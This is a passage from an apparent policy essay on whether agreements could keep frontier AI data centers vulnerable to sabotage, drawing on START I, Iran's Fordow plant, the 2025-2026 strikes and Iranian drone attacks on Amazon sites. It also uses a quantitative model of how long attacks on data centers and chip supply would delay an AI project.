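Large data centers are easier to track than missiles. A launcher can leave its garage and be far away within hours, which is why the treaties set deadlines in hours. A data center stays put, so its declared address will almost certainly still be right months later, and negotiators would have little need for surprise displays. They could restrict spare sites ready to take relocated chips, as START I restricted spare garages.

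START I's rule for silos may be more useful here than its rules for trucks. A new silo counted toward the limits, even without a missile, once workers had finished the excavation and poured the concrete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first. An AI agreement could likewise treat an underground data center as a violation when digging starts, long before anyone installs a chip.

The computing work, however, can move from one building to another. Suppose a country has 23 data centers that could each train its most advanced model, and it uses one at a time. Its rival knows all 23 addresses but has only a 1 in 23 chance of picking the right one, as with a cluster of MX shelters. The owner could move the project by sending files over a network, so satellites would have no giant transporter to watch. The rival could attack all 23 sites, but most of them might be serving ordinary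 businesses.

An agreement could cap the number of sites big enough for such a project, or require the owner to declare which one it was using. Checking the declaration would take some form of inspection inside the site, because a satellite looking through an opened roof would see only racks of computers.

When training runs at several sites at once, none of them is an empty shelter, so an attack on any site does some damage. The attacker's problem is having to strike repeatedly, rather than having to guess which site to hit. A cap on the number of large sites would help with this too, though how low it had to be would depend on how well distributed training works.

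START I's permission to disperse in a crisis is the hardest part to reconcile with agreed vulnerability. Each superpower could accept displays and small garages in peacetime because it could send its launchers into the forest when it feared an attack. Under MAIM, a crisis is when the rival wants the project exposed. If an AI agreement copied the dispersal clause, a government could stop inspections and scatter its computing work while its rival was deciding whether to strike. Without the clause, the government would have to leave its data centers where they were and hope the rival did not strike. The superpowers kept many missiles in silos at known locations, but they also had submarines in case they lost the silos. A country that concentrated its frontier AI project in a few exposed data centers might have no such reserve.

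## The limit on Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow

Some buried data centers may already exist by the time governments negotiate over them, and the governments will then have to settle what the owners can do inside. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran faced this problem at Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant under a mountain near the city of Qom. They let Iran keep the tunnels but barred it from enriching uranium there, and Iran resumed enrichment less than four years after the halt began.

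### A small plant under a mountain

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines linked in groups called cascades. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons designers want about 90 percent.

Before the deal, Fordow held about 3,000 centrifuges, but only 700 were enriching uranium, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges under the deal, about two-thirds of its total. Iran therefore had nearly 20,000 before the deal, roughly 15 percent of them at Fordow.

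That share understates what the plant could do. In natural uranium, every kilogram of uranium-235 comes with about 140 kilograms of other uranium. At 20 percent enrichment only 4 of those kilograms remain, and at 90 percent about 0.1. Centrifuges have therefore done most of the work by the time uranium reaches 20 percent, and a small plant can enrich it the rest of the way to 90 percent. Iran began enriching at Fordow in December 2011 and was producing uranium enriched to 20 percent there by January 2012.

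Iran started building Fordow in secret in 2006 and told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, only in September 2009, after Western intelligence agencies had found it. Iranian officials said they had put the plant inside a mountain because Israel kept threatening to attack such sites.

### The zone of immunity

In November 2011 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, told CNN that in "probably three quarters" of a year nobody would be able to do anything practical about Iran's program. He said Iran was entering a zone of immunity by spreading its work over more sites "with many more hidden elements", as The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb* quotes him. By February 2012 he was stressing hardening as well as dispersal and concealment, and Katz's *Barak* connects that warning to Iran's decision to start up Fordow, close to 100 meters underground.

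The argument was more about Israel's weapons than Iran's intentions. Israel could damage the program in 2011, but once Iran had moved the important work out of reach, Israel would have to rely on the United States. Leon Panetta, the American defense secretary, told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye". *Restraining an Ally*, a 2018 history of the episode, says the United States could wait much longer because it had heavier bombs and the aircraft to carry them. It also says Israel defined the nuclear threshold as the point at which Iran's program could survive an Israeli attack and quickly produce a bomb, while President Obama defined it as building one.

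A Council on Foreign Relations commentary objected that Barak had upended the previous understanding of the red line. Barak conceded that Iran's leader had not ordered a weapon, but he wanted to act based on how well protected the program was. *What is the zone of immunity?*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, raises a more basic difficulty. A strike that "derails" a program presumably delays it, and nobody can say when the program has become immune unless they specify how long a delay counts as derailing it.

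Israel did not attack in 2012. *Restraining an Ally* argues that its leaders had created a war scare to get a firmer American commitment, though Barak also recalled that a confidant of the prime minister asked him about a strike two weeks before the American election. Barak's forecast was probably right about Israel, whose own attacks in June 2025 apparently did not breach the underground halls, but he was wrong to say "no one", since American bombers reached Fordow more than thirteen years after he made it.

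### What the deal restricted

Iran signed the deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany in July 2015, in return for relief from sanctions. The terms for Fordow, in USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015), were specific:

- For 15 years Iran would not enrich uranium there, do research on enriching it, or keep any nuclear material on the site.
- It could keep 1,044 centrifuges of its oldest type, in six cascades in one wing. Two cascades would make stable isotopes, which are not nuclear fuel, in partnership with Russia. The other four would sit idle.
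- The plant would become a "nuclear, physics, and technology centre" open to foreign researchers.
- IAEA inspectors could visit as often as every day.

Enrichment continued at Natanz, where Iran could run 5,060 of the same centrifuges for 10 years and enrich to at most 3.67 percent for 15 years. Natanz was to be Iran's only enrichment site for those 15 years, so the deal limited dispersal as well as the use of a hardened site. The main plant at Natanz is also underground, but bombs can reach it more easily than Fordow. The deal therefore confined Iran's permitted enrichment to the more vulnerable of its two plants, whether or not the negotiators thought of it that way.

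The deal let Iran keep Fordow's tunnels intact. Workers removed the centrifuges and piping from one wing, and later the cables and pumps, and put the equipment under IAEA monitoring in an underground hall at Natanz. The deal was harsher at other sites. Iran removed and disabled the core of its reactor at Arak, and it had to inject epoxy resin into the pipes of one cascade at a pilot plant. The terms for Fordow did not stop Iran from defending the tunnels, and in 2016, when the site held no uranium, Iran stationed S-300 anti-aircraft missiles there.

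### The way back

The IAEA certified in January 2016 that Iran had stopped enriching at Fordow. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them one at a time.

| Date | Enrichment at Fordow |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Resumes, with an announced level of 5 percent |
| January 2021 | Reaches 20 percent |
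| By early 2023 | Reaches 60 percent, and inspectors find some uranium at 83.7 percent |

Iran announced and carried out the restart in the same month, using centrifuges the deal had let it keep. Fordow had originally taken about five years to build and start up. If Iran had filled in the tunnels in 2016, it would have had to dig new ones before enriching uranium again at a comparable depth. A limit on construction, rather than on use, would therefore have delayed a restart by years instead of weeks.

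The comparison is a little unfair to the negotiators. Fordow already existed in 2015, so a limit on construction would have meant demolishing it, which Iran might well have refused. The Soviet Union did dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, but had little need for it. Demolishing Fordow would also not have stopped Iran from enriching uranium to 60 percent, because Iran could do that at Natanz. It would have kept enrichment where an attacker could reach it, which matters a great deal for agreed vulnerability but was only part of the deal's purpose.

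Time limits also weaken a restriction on use. Even if the United States had stayed in the agreement and Iran had complied throughout, Iran could have lawfully resumed enrichment at Fordow after 15 years, and the mountain would still have protected the plant.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025. On June 22, six American B-2 bombers dropped twelve GBU-57 bombs on Fordow. Two more fell on Natanz, and American cruise missiles hit the site at Isfahan. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (5)* (2025) confirmed the attacks on all three sites the same day.

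The GBU-57 bomb weighs 30,000 pounds, and the B-2 is the only aircraft that can deliver it in combat. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the bomb's reported penetration depth at 60 meters and Fordow's reported depth at 80 meters or more. CSIS infers from the precision of the attack on Fordow that the planners knew a great deal about the plant's design. The United States has few of these bombs and is still replacing the ones it used.

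President Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated, in a preliminary assessment made with low confidence, that they had set the nuclear program back by months, while other American officials said around two years. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said in September 2025 that the attack had destroyed almost all the sensitive equipment at Fordow, but that Iran could still enrich its existing stockpile to 90 percent within a few weeks.

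Some of these judgments concern only Fordow, while others concern Iran's whole nuclear program. Fordow seems to be out of action, and satellite images from the summer of 2026 showed no attempt to restore it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. But Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and Grossi said in March 2026 that he believed much of its most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. RUSI's question about how much delay counts as success remained open after the bombing.

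### Deeper sites and missing inspectors

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, and in the first days bombs damaged entrances to the underground plant at Natanz. *IAEA confirms entrances to Iran’s Natanz enrichment plant were bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA detected no further damage to the plant, which the 2025 strikes had already severely damaged. Nuclear Engineering International's *Natanz strikes continue* describes a second attack on the site, in which the United States used bunker-busting bombs, according to Israeli media.

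Attention has since moved to Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex about two kilometers from Natanz. Iran announced it in 2020 as a centrifuge assembly plant, after suspected Israeli sabotage of a workshop above ground. This is an awkward precedent for MAIM because the attack on an exposed building seems to have led Iran to put the replacement under granite.

Pickaxe Mountain had not been attacked in either war by September 2026, when Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the United States was developing ways to strike it. CSIS found more road activity there in 2026 than in any earlier year, along with new concrete at the entrances. It could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges inside, but it doubted that the site was ready to enrich uranium. Six years after the announcement, Iran was apparently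 still fitting it out. Estimates of its depth, often 80 to 100 meters, are also uncertain because analysts base them on the volume of excavated rock, which is the same whether a tunnel runs downward or straight into the mountain.

Satellite images have reliably shown that Iran is building, but have revealed little about how deep or for what purpose. A ban on any large tunnel under a data center would therefore be much easier to check from space than a limit on depth.

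Such a ban would have to mention tunnels explicitly. In a memorandum of June 17, 2026, Iran promised the United States that it would maintain "the current status quo of its nuclear program". CSIS found that construction at Pickaxe Mountain continued rapidly while the memorandum applied. Iran could argue that pouring concrete at a site with no declared nuclear material did not change its nuclear program. The Pacific freeze of 1922 applied the words "status quo" to fortifications and bases, so new construction plainly violated it.

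The strikes have also left the IAEA knowing much less about the program. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the agency as saying in November 2026 that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on November 19.

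Iran is also digging at a site near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Visible work began in December 2025, and by November 24, 2026, the site had at least four active tunnel entrances. It may be a missile base, but the analysts who identified it do not rule out a nuclear purpose (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). On November 26, Trump said that if the United States attacked Iran again, it would "definitely hit Pickaxe Mountain".

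### From centrifuges to chips

The campaign against Iran's program, which Hendrycks and Khoja cite as a parallel for MAIM, shows that governments will bomb a rival's technology project, even one under a mountain. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the attacks are weak evidence that the United States or China would risk doing the same to each other.

The 2015 deal was also one-sided. Iran restricted its own sites in exchange for money and trade, while the other parties accepted no similar limits on theirs. Once the United States reimposed sanctions, Iran had little to gain from keeping Fordow idle. Under a mutual agreement on data centers, a government that reopened its bunkers would free its rival to do the same. This gives each side a better reason for restraint than Iran had, at least while both think they would lose from a race to build underground.

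Centrifuge halls are far smaller than frontier data centers and need much less power and cooling, so Iran's success at burying them is weak evidence of how quickly anyone could bury compute. But limits on use would probably be weaker for computers than for centrifuges. Iran had to bring uranium back into Fordow and run it through the machines for months to build up a stockpile, while the owner of a bunker full of chips licensed for weather forecasting could switch them to training a forbidden model by loading different software.

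Removing the chips from an existing bunker would give some warning of its reuse, but trucks could bring them back. If negotiators had to let the bunker remain, they could get more warning by also requiring the owner to remove the substations and cooling equipment, much as Iran stripped the second wing at Fordow. Filling in the bunker would give the most warning.

Negotiators would also have to decide whose weapons a site must remain vulnerable to. In 2012 Fordow was too deep for Israel's bombs but within reach of America's. A data center under a moderate layer of rock might likewise be safe from Chinese conventional weapons but not from American ones. If the same depth limit applied to both countries, it would have to be shallow enough for the country with the weaker bombs to destroy the other's sites.

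## What attacks on data centers have done and could do

Iran, the target of the attacks on Fordow and Natanz, has itself carried out what may be the first wartime attacks on data centers. They began on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks leave little doubt that fairly cheap weapons can put an ordinary data center out of service. It is harder to say how long such damage would delay a state determined to build superintelligence. That depends mostly on how fast the state can replace what it loses.

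### Iran's attacks on Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computing power from groups of data centers called regions. It divides each region into availability zones with separate power supplies, so that an accident in one zone leaves the others running. Amazon first reported, in a notice quoted by 404 Media, that "objects" had struck one zone in the UAE and started a fire. The fire department then shut off the power, including the generators. Customers also reported outages in a second of the region's three zones, so separating the zones did not protect against an attacker who could hit more than one place.

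On March 2 Amazon attributed the damage to drones. In a notice quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*, it said the drone in Bahrain had landed close to the site. The company reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported the next day that Amazon expected recovery to be "prolonged".

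The outages disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations.

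Later in March, Reuters reported that drone activity had disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region a second time. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) noted that Amazon's public dashboard did not list this as a new event. On July 21 the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. Neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials confirmed this at the time. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) pointed out that the region had already been offline for months, so an outage there was not evidence of a new attack.

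Amazon said on September 15 that it could not restore access to anything stored only in the UAE zone that had caught fire (notice quoted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region was effectively offline after damage to several zones. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update "in the coming months". Most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

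An AI developer would probably recover in a similar way. It can keep copies of a model's weights in several places, so an attack on one data center might not destroy the model. But it cannot copy the chips, so if it has no spare compute elsewhere, training would stop or slow until it gets more.

The disruption of more than six months is a poor estimate of how long a government in a hurry would take to rebuild. Amazon could serve many of its customers from other countries and had little reason to rush expensive equipment into a war zone. The attacks also had little effect on its wider business. Haranas reports that Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, and that it announced another $6 billion campus in Louisiana a few weeks before the September notice.

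### The Emirati response

In March the Revolutionary Guards declared sites in the Middle East linked to 18 American technology firms, including Microsoft, Intel and Oracle, "legitimate targets", according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). The Guards also warned employees to leave their workplaces.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project near Abu Dhabi that OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others are backing. The project is the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus. The video included a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public, but two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the map was right. This is some evidence for the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that large AI sites are hard to hide, at least during construction.

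The UAE has since been reconsidering the whole campus, which was originally planned for about 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi. Reuters' sources now expect a network of data centers spread across the country, some of them underground (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials are considering putting the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. They also plan to add drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete. The plans are not final, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned. The first phase is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection.

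An agreement to keep data centers vulnerable would forbid or restrict much of what the UAE is considering. An exception for light defenses could allow the jammers and some of the interceptors, but not the underground halls, and a limit on dispersal might rule out the network of sites. Yet the UAE has an ordinary reason for these measures, because a neighbor has bombed data centers on its territory. Daniel Benaim, a former American official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that hardening critical infrastructure is "vitally necessary" and that every country in the region will look for ways to reduce the risk. Some of the protected sites would contain American chips and serve American companies.

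Private investors may be less willing to stay than the Emirati government. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus's capacity but had not signed a lease well over a year after the announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war is an obvious reason to hesitate, but OpenAI had already gone about nine months without signing when the war began.

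The Gulf attacks are weak evidence that MAIM would work. Iran was already at war with the United States, and it hit commercial cloud sites in smaller countries without nuclear weapons. It wanted to punish a company for helping the American military, not to stop anyone from building superintelligence. An attack on a frontier AI project inside the United States or China would risk a much more dangerous response, and the attacker would care far more about how long the attack delayed the project.

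### How long strikes would delay an AI project

A quantitative model from 2026 offers the most direct estimate of that delay. It covers physical attacks on data centers and on the factories that supply them with chips. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a target, the amount of "effective compute" needed to train AI at a given level. The targets correspond to a superhuman AI researcher and to superintelligence. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as many calculations doubles it.
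2. Forecast how much compute each country would have without an attack. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute and falls to 9 percent by the date of the attack, because the modeler assumes that tighter controls will cut some of its access to American chips.
3. Estimate how quickly algorithms improve. This also depends on compute, since researchers need chips to run experiments.
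4. Remove the compute that an attack destroys or prevents, and measure how much later the country reaches the target.

The results differ widely with the choice of targets and the date of the attack.

| Attack | Delay in the model |
|---|---|
| Largest data centers, destroying 50 to 90 percent of existing compute | Very little |
| Chip supply alone | At its peak nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
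| Data centers and chip supply together | Not much longer at its peak, but still substantial for later attacks |
| Both, followed by destruction of 90 percent of new compute every month | Much longer |

In the model, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by at most three years, even if the attacker keeps destroying new data centers. Across all attack dates, the modeler suggests treating physical sabotage as a delay of roughly one to five years.

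Destroying 90 percent of a country's AI chips would achieve so little because most of the chips the country will need do not exist yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 units of compute and that its total triples every year. An attack destroys 90 units, but chip deliveries continue as planned. A year later the country has 210 units instead of 300, and a year after that it has 810 instead of 900. Without the attack, it would have reached 810 units only about five weeks earlier. This example leaves out the research the country would have done on the destroyed chips, which the model includes.

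Attacking the chip supply does more than attacking data centers because it prevents future compute, and only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips. But it works best years before anyone builds dangerous AI, when a government would have the least evidence to justify it. Once the danger is plain, the data centers' owner has already installed most of the chips it needs, so the attacker must target the data centers themselves.

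The modeler estimates that a serious attack would involve several dozen targets across data centers and chip suppliers. A delay of several years would therefore require action at the top rung of the MAIM escalation ladder. Such an attack would be harder for China than for the United States, because the United States has more sites and China's military is less able to reach targets overseas. China also depends heavily on American-designed chips, so an attack on the suppliers would damage its own AI projects.

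### Replacing the lost compute

New construction is the simplest way to recover, and in the model it undoes most of the damage from a single attack on data centers. The owner can also pool the surviving chips. In the version of the model with pooling, the government gives the leading AI company 90% of the country's remaining compute and 90% of any built later, and the company uses all of it for research instead of serving customers.

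Suppose the leading company has 20 of its country's 100 units of compute before an attack destroys 70 of them. If the government gives it nine-tenths of the remaining 30, it has 27, more than it started with. The attacker would have to destroy about 78 units to bring the company back down to 20. In the model, pooling compute this way nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centers and chip supply. After an attack on chip supply alone, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had in peace.

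Pooling chips would hurt the rest of the economy, since businesses would lose AI services they depend on. It also works only once. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to concentrate its compute anyway, in clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so that at least one Chinese company can nearly match the American ones. If China does this before an attack, it will have few chips left to pool afterward, and those clusters would be obvious targets. The United States, whose compute is divided among competing companies, has more to gain from pooling in an emergency.

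Better algorithms are harder to attack than chips or buildings. If researchers halve the number of calculations needed to train an AI system, they can train it with half the chips, and an attack on data centers would not erase that knowledge. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that improvements in algorithms and hardware do not depend on large clusters in particular places, so it is hard to see how MAIM would stop them, and that large data centers will eventually be unnecessary for advancing the frontier. The paper may be right about the eventual need for large data centers, but its claim that attacks would not stop algorithmic progress goes too far. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, and they increasingly use AI to design them, both of which take compute. The model therefore treats attacks as slowing the discovery of new algorithms.

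### Would the victim keep building?

The model assumes that the victim wants to continue, pays whatever that costs and keeps to its original construction schedule, so it is not very surprising that the victim eventually succeeds. But a government that feared further attacks might give in instead of continuing. In that case, a strike that delays the project by only a few months in the model could end it.

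The assumption about money is also doubtful. The modeler concedes that attacks would frighten private investors and data center insurers, and expects that the government might pay instead. Amazon's continued spending in 2026 only weakly supports the assumption, because Amazon could build in Louisiana while Iran was bombing the Gulf. If an enemy were bombing Louisiana, Amazon would have no comparably safe place to build in the United States.

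Changing the invented example shows how much this matters. In every row below the country begins with 100 units and loses 90.

| Growth without an attack | Construction after the attack | Compute after two years | Compute without an attack | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | As planned | 810 | 900 | About 5 weeks |
| Triples every year | Half as much as planned | 410 | 900 | About 9 months |
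| Rises by half every year | As planned | 135 | 225 | About 15 months |

If investors withdraw half their money, then after two years the country is nine months behind instead of five weeks. Slower growth in compute makes an even bigger difference, because existing chips then account for more of the total. The modeler expects limits on electricity and chip production to slow this growth eventually. Attacks on data centers would then do more lasting damage than during today's construction boom, unless better algorithms compensated.

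The three-year limit also depends on AI research speeding up sharply once AI systems do most of it, with algorithms improving so fast that the victim needs far less compute than before. Anyone who doubts this acceleration should expect strikes to cause longer delays, but also has less reason to fear a rival's project, because Hendrycks and colleagues think the same acceleration would turn a small lead into a strategic monopoly. Strikes would therefore cause the shortest delays under the same conditions that would make a government desperate enough to attack.

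Some of the modeler's assumptions favor the attacker, including that strikes on a nuclear-armed state succeed and that compute stays concentrated in a few very large clusters. The three-year figure is probably too low if the victim's investors panic and too high if the victim has scattered its chips, so it is too imprecise to base a war plan or an arms control agreement on.

### Consequences for a ban on hardening

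An agreement to keep data centers vulnerable would preserve a rival's ability to destroy them, but that ability matters less if the victim can replace them quickly. A government that left its sites exposed for years, at some risk of attack by Russia or terrorists, would let its rival delay its AI projects but probably not stop them.

A ban on hardening seems most useful in the scenario with repeated strikes, where the attacker has to keep destroying new data centers as the victim builds them. If the victim could build the new ones underground, the campaign would soon fail. But a government under bombardment is unlikely to keep obeying the ban. The modeler expects an attack to drive AI projects into dispersed and hardened sites under military control. The UAE started reviewing its plans soon after Iran's first attacks, much as Iran had earlier turned to tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain. The agreement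 would probably last only until the first strike, but a state that had obeyed it until then would at least have no bunkers ready and would have to spend time digging them.

Negotiators could also try to limit the replacement of destroyed compute. An AI agreement could cap the number of advanced chips in storage, as START I did with spare missiles, or forbid empty data centers with power and cooling already connected. This would make the effects of a strike last longer. It would not affect newly made chips, which are the main source of new compute in the model. Limiting those would require an agreement to limit the growth of compute itself, which is much more ambitious than a promise not to build bunkers.

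Defenders of MAIM can reply that delay is enough. If one country is six months ahead, delaying its project by a year puts it six months behind, provided that it does not retaliate in kind. A delay could also give the two governments time to negotiate. The modeler suggests that China might use the threat of strikes to obtain mutual verification, which would make it harder for the United States to hide a project later. This is a reasonable hope, although it would be hard to build trust in the months after a bombing. Both governments might instead race harder and give less attention to safety, in which case the delay would do little to prevent a loss of control.

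The other reply is that states may never need to bomb anything. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer less escalatory measures, and the modeler leaves open whether repeated cyberattacks or economic sanctions could deter a project without physical strikes. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much cyberattacks or sanctions would delay a project. Cyberattacks on well-defended systems also tend to become less effective with use, because each one reveals a weakness that the victim can repair.

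This reply supports MAIM more than it supports a ban on hardening. Burying a data center does not stop a hacker or a disloyal employee, so if cyber sabotage is what restrains the two countries, a promise not to bury gains little. The ban would still matter as a backstop, since a government might defy cyberattacks more readily if it knew that nothing worse could follow. But *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to every form of sabotage short of ballistic attack, deterrence would rest on that threat alone and be dangerously unstable. In that situation, a ban on hardening would keep the threat of missiles usable after milder threats had failed.

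## How fast AI computing could be buried or dispersed

A ban on burying or dispersing data centers gives useful warning only if the forbidden work is slow. For this agreement, breakout time is how long a state would need to bury or disperse its AI project enough that a rival's strikes would no longer stop it. Digging new tunnels for a large project would probably take years, but spreading the same chips over many ordinary sites might take only months. Companies already split training between distant data centers for commercial reasons.

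### Protection and capability

Breakout time here means the time a state needs to protect its AI computing from attack, not the time it needs to build dangerous AI. In nuclear diplomacy, breakout usually means gaining a capability, by making enough uranium for a bomb. A state could complete its breakout with only a mediocre AI system inside a mountain, or it could build superintelligence in a building that is easy to bomb.

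If a tunnel takes four years to build and superintelligence is one year away, the project will succeed or fail long before the tunnel is ready, so a rival can ignore the digging and monitor the AI work. If the tunnel takes one year and superintelligence is four years away, the rival has one year in which it can still stop the project by force, and for the three years after that it can only watch. A warning then helps, provided that the rival can notice the digging, decide what to do and act within the first year.

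Even if an intelligence recursion takes months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, the state chooses when to start it. A patient government would finish its shelter first, forcing its rival to attack a construction site with nothing dangerous in it or lose the chance to attack. A government with a competitor close behind would risk being overtaken if it waited. The time needed to bury a data center is therefore a better safeguard in a close race than against a state with a long lead.

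### Data centers underground

Hendrycks and colleagues write that building a data center underground can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, or several additional years, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. They cite no source for either estimate. They add that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is much harder than cooling a small one, and that refitting a finished site for ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult.

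Existing underground data centers are small compared with those used for frontier AI. Most occupy old caves, mines or military shelters rather than space dug for them, according to *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026). The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof uses a civil defense bunker from 1943, about 100 feet below Stockholm. Iron Mountain, a records company, has a data center in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania.

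Lefdal, a former mine on a Norwegian fjord, is among the largest underground data centers. Its owners announced the project in 2015 and opened it in 2017, and its 75 halls could eventually use up to 200 megawatts, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center*. Only 20 megawatts were available until 2023. A new grid connection then raised this to 80, Capacity (2023) reported. Lefdal took eight years from its announcement to reach that capacity, although a shortage of customers may have held it back more than any engineering problem.

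The Chinese internet company Tencent built part of a data center inside a 100-meter-high hill in Guizhou province. It combined new tunnels with natural caves, reportedly to the highest civil defense standard, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*. TechNode's *Tencent to store its most valuable data in Guizhou* (2018) reported that the site began trial operation in May 2018. Only 50,000 of the site's planned 300,000 servers are for the tunnels, according to Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). If we assume each of those servers draws 400 watts, the underground part uses about 20 megawatts.

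Nobody has buried anything close to a whole frontier AI project, and developers are planning single campuses of more than a gigawatt. Floor space is not the main obstacle. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that 10 gigawatts would run about 51,000 racks of recent Nvidia chips. At that rate, 500 megawatts would run about 2,550 racks. Tencent's 30,000 square meters of tunnel would give each of those racks nearly 12 square meters, though the cooling and electrical equipment would need much of that space.

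Removing heat is harder. The Lefdal mine uses fjord water at 8 degrees Celsius for cooling, according to Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month*. One level of the mine has 12 heat exchangers that can each remove 7.5 megawatts of heat, according to BeBeez. A 500-megawatt site would need 67 such exchangers and enough cold water to supply them. Tencent expected outside air to cool its tunnels for about 70 percent of the year, but moving that much air requires large openings. Few places are likely to have solid rock, plentiful cold water and a strong grid connection.

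The power and water also have to come from outside. Lefdal's owners put the transformers deep in the mountain to protect them from intruders and drones, but the electricity still comes from the regional grid. A rival that could not reach the chips might still cut off their power or water, which would stop the computing until someone repaired the supply. A state in this position would have protected its hardware but not fully completed its breakout. How much its rival could achieve would depend on how long the repairs took.

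The estimated cost of several hundred billion dollars is less of a deterrent than it sounds, because it may be largely the normal price of a 10-gigawatt project above ground. By Epoch AI's figures, such a project would cost about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks of chips. A state could also bury only part of its compute. At Epoch AI's price of $12 million per megawatt, an ordinary 500-megawatt data center costs about $6 billion without chips. If burial multiplied that by five, it would cost $30 billion, about a seventh of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. The owner could move chips there from its exposed sites.

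Lefdal's operator says that using the mine costs 40 to 50 percent of what an above-ground data center would. The operator has a commercial interest in quoting a low figure, and miners had already removed the rock, so this is weak evidence of what new tunnels would cost.

The claim about time has better support. Iran took about five years to get Fordow running and had not finished Pickaxe Mountain after six, though sanctions and the threat of attack may have slowed both.

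### Splitting a training run

To train a model, chips process data in batches. After each batch they calculate how to adjust the model's weights, and they have to combine their results before starting the next one. Fast cables make this quick inside a data center, but home internet connections would be far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Over such connections, each exchange of results would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

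Developers with enough money can install faster links. In its study of the power problem, Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable would connect them. The sites would work on each batch for about five seconds and spend less than a quarter of a second exchanging results. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the construction budget, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

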